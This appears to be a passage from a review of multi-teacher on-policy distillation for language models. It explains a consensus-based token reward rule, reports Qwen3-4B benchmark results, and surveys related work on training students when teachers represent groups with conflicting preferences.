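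In *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, Lin, Long and colleagues (2026) let all the teachers guide every response. Their method follows from a finding about single teachers. Replacing the advantage with +1 when the teacher gives a token a higher probability than the student does, and −1 when it gives a lower one, worked about as well as the usual advantage. Only tokens whose probabilities under the two models differed by a factor of more than about 2.2 (a log-ratio of 0.8) had to move in the right direction. In one experiment, training on fewer than 1.5% of the tokens was enough.

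With several teachers, the rule for each token is as follows.

- If every teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does, the reward is +1. If every teacher gives it a lower one, the reward is −1.
- If the teachers disagree, the reward follows the teacher for the prompt's domain, unless another teacher differs from the student by more than ε in the opposite direction.
- Otherwise the reward is zero.

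Suppose that, on a mathematics prompt with ε = 0.8, the mathematics teacher gives a token a higher probability than the student does. If the code teacher gives that token 60% of the student's probability, the log-ratio is −0.51 and the reward is +1. At 30% of the student's probability, the log-ratio is −1.20 and the reward is zero.

The team tested this on Qwen3-4B with a mathematics teacher and a code teacher.

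| Model | Mathematics, average of six benchmarks | Code, average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 42.0% | 51.5% |
| Routed distillation | 64.2% | 55.8% |
| Consensus, ε = 0 | 64.2% | 55.9% |
| Consensus, ε = 0.8 | 65.4% | 58.3% |
| Teacher for that domain | 66.0% | 60.9% |

With ε = 0, any disagreement blocked the update, and late in training more than 90% of tokens had a reward of zero. The more tolerant rule did better than routing, especially on code. A related method in *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) also has the other teachers assess each response. Unlike routing, both methods require running every teacher on every response.

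The consensus rule still depends on a designated expert to settle mild disagreements, and there may not be one for questions of values. On tokens where groups disagree strongly, the reward is zero, so training leaves the student's behaviour roughly as it was. Using the rule therefore means choosing to default to the starting model's behaviour in those cases.

No one appears to have published a test of multi-teacher on-policy distillation in which the teachers represent groups with conflicting preferences. The closest example is *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses two teachers, an expert in carrying out tasks and an alignment expert trained for helpfulness, safety and conversation, and assigns one of them to each response. These teachers could disagree about a risky request, but they represent different skills, not different people. *Imprinting* (2026) tests whether a teacher's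 attitudes pass to a student through answers to unrelated questions. Its teachers either accept or avoid harmful requests, but each student learns from only one teacher, and only from answers to science and mathematics questions.

Researchers have handled conflicting preferences more directly through rewards. *LEMUR* (2026) fits a separate reward model to each of two simulated people who want different behaviour from a robot. As their preferences moved further apart, the method still achieved over 90% of the return possible with exact knowledge of the preferences. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee and Cho, 2026) trains one language model whose prompt states the desired balance of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and concentrates training on the balances where the model currently performs worst.

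Stating the preference in the prompt would also make routing possible. A developer could train a teacher for each group and use the stated preference to choose the teacher for each prompt. The student could then match each teacher exactly, because the two groups' prompts would differ. Each user would get an answer suited to their group, but this would not help when everyone has to receive the same answer.
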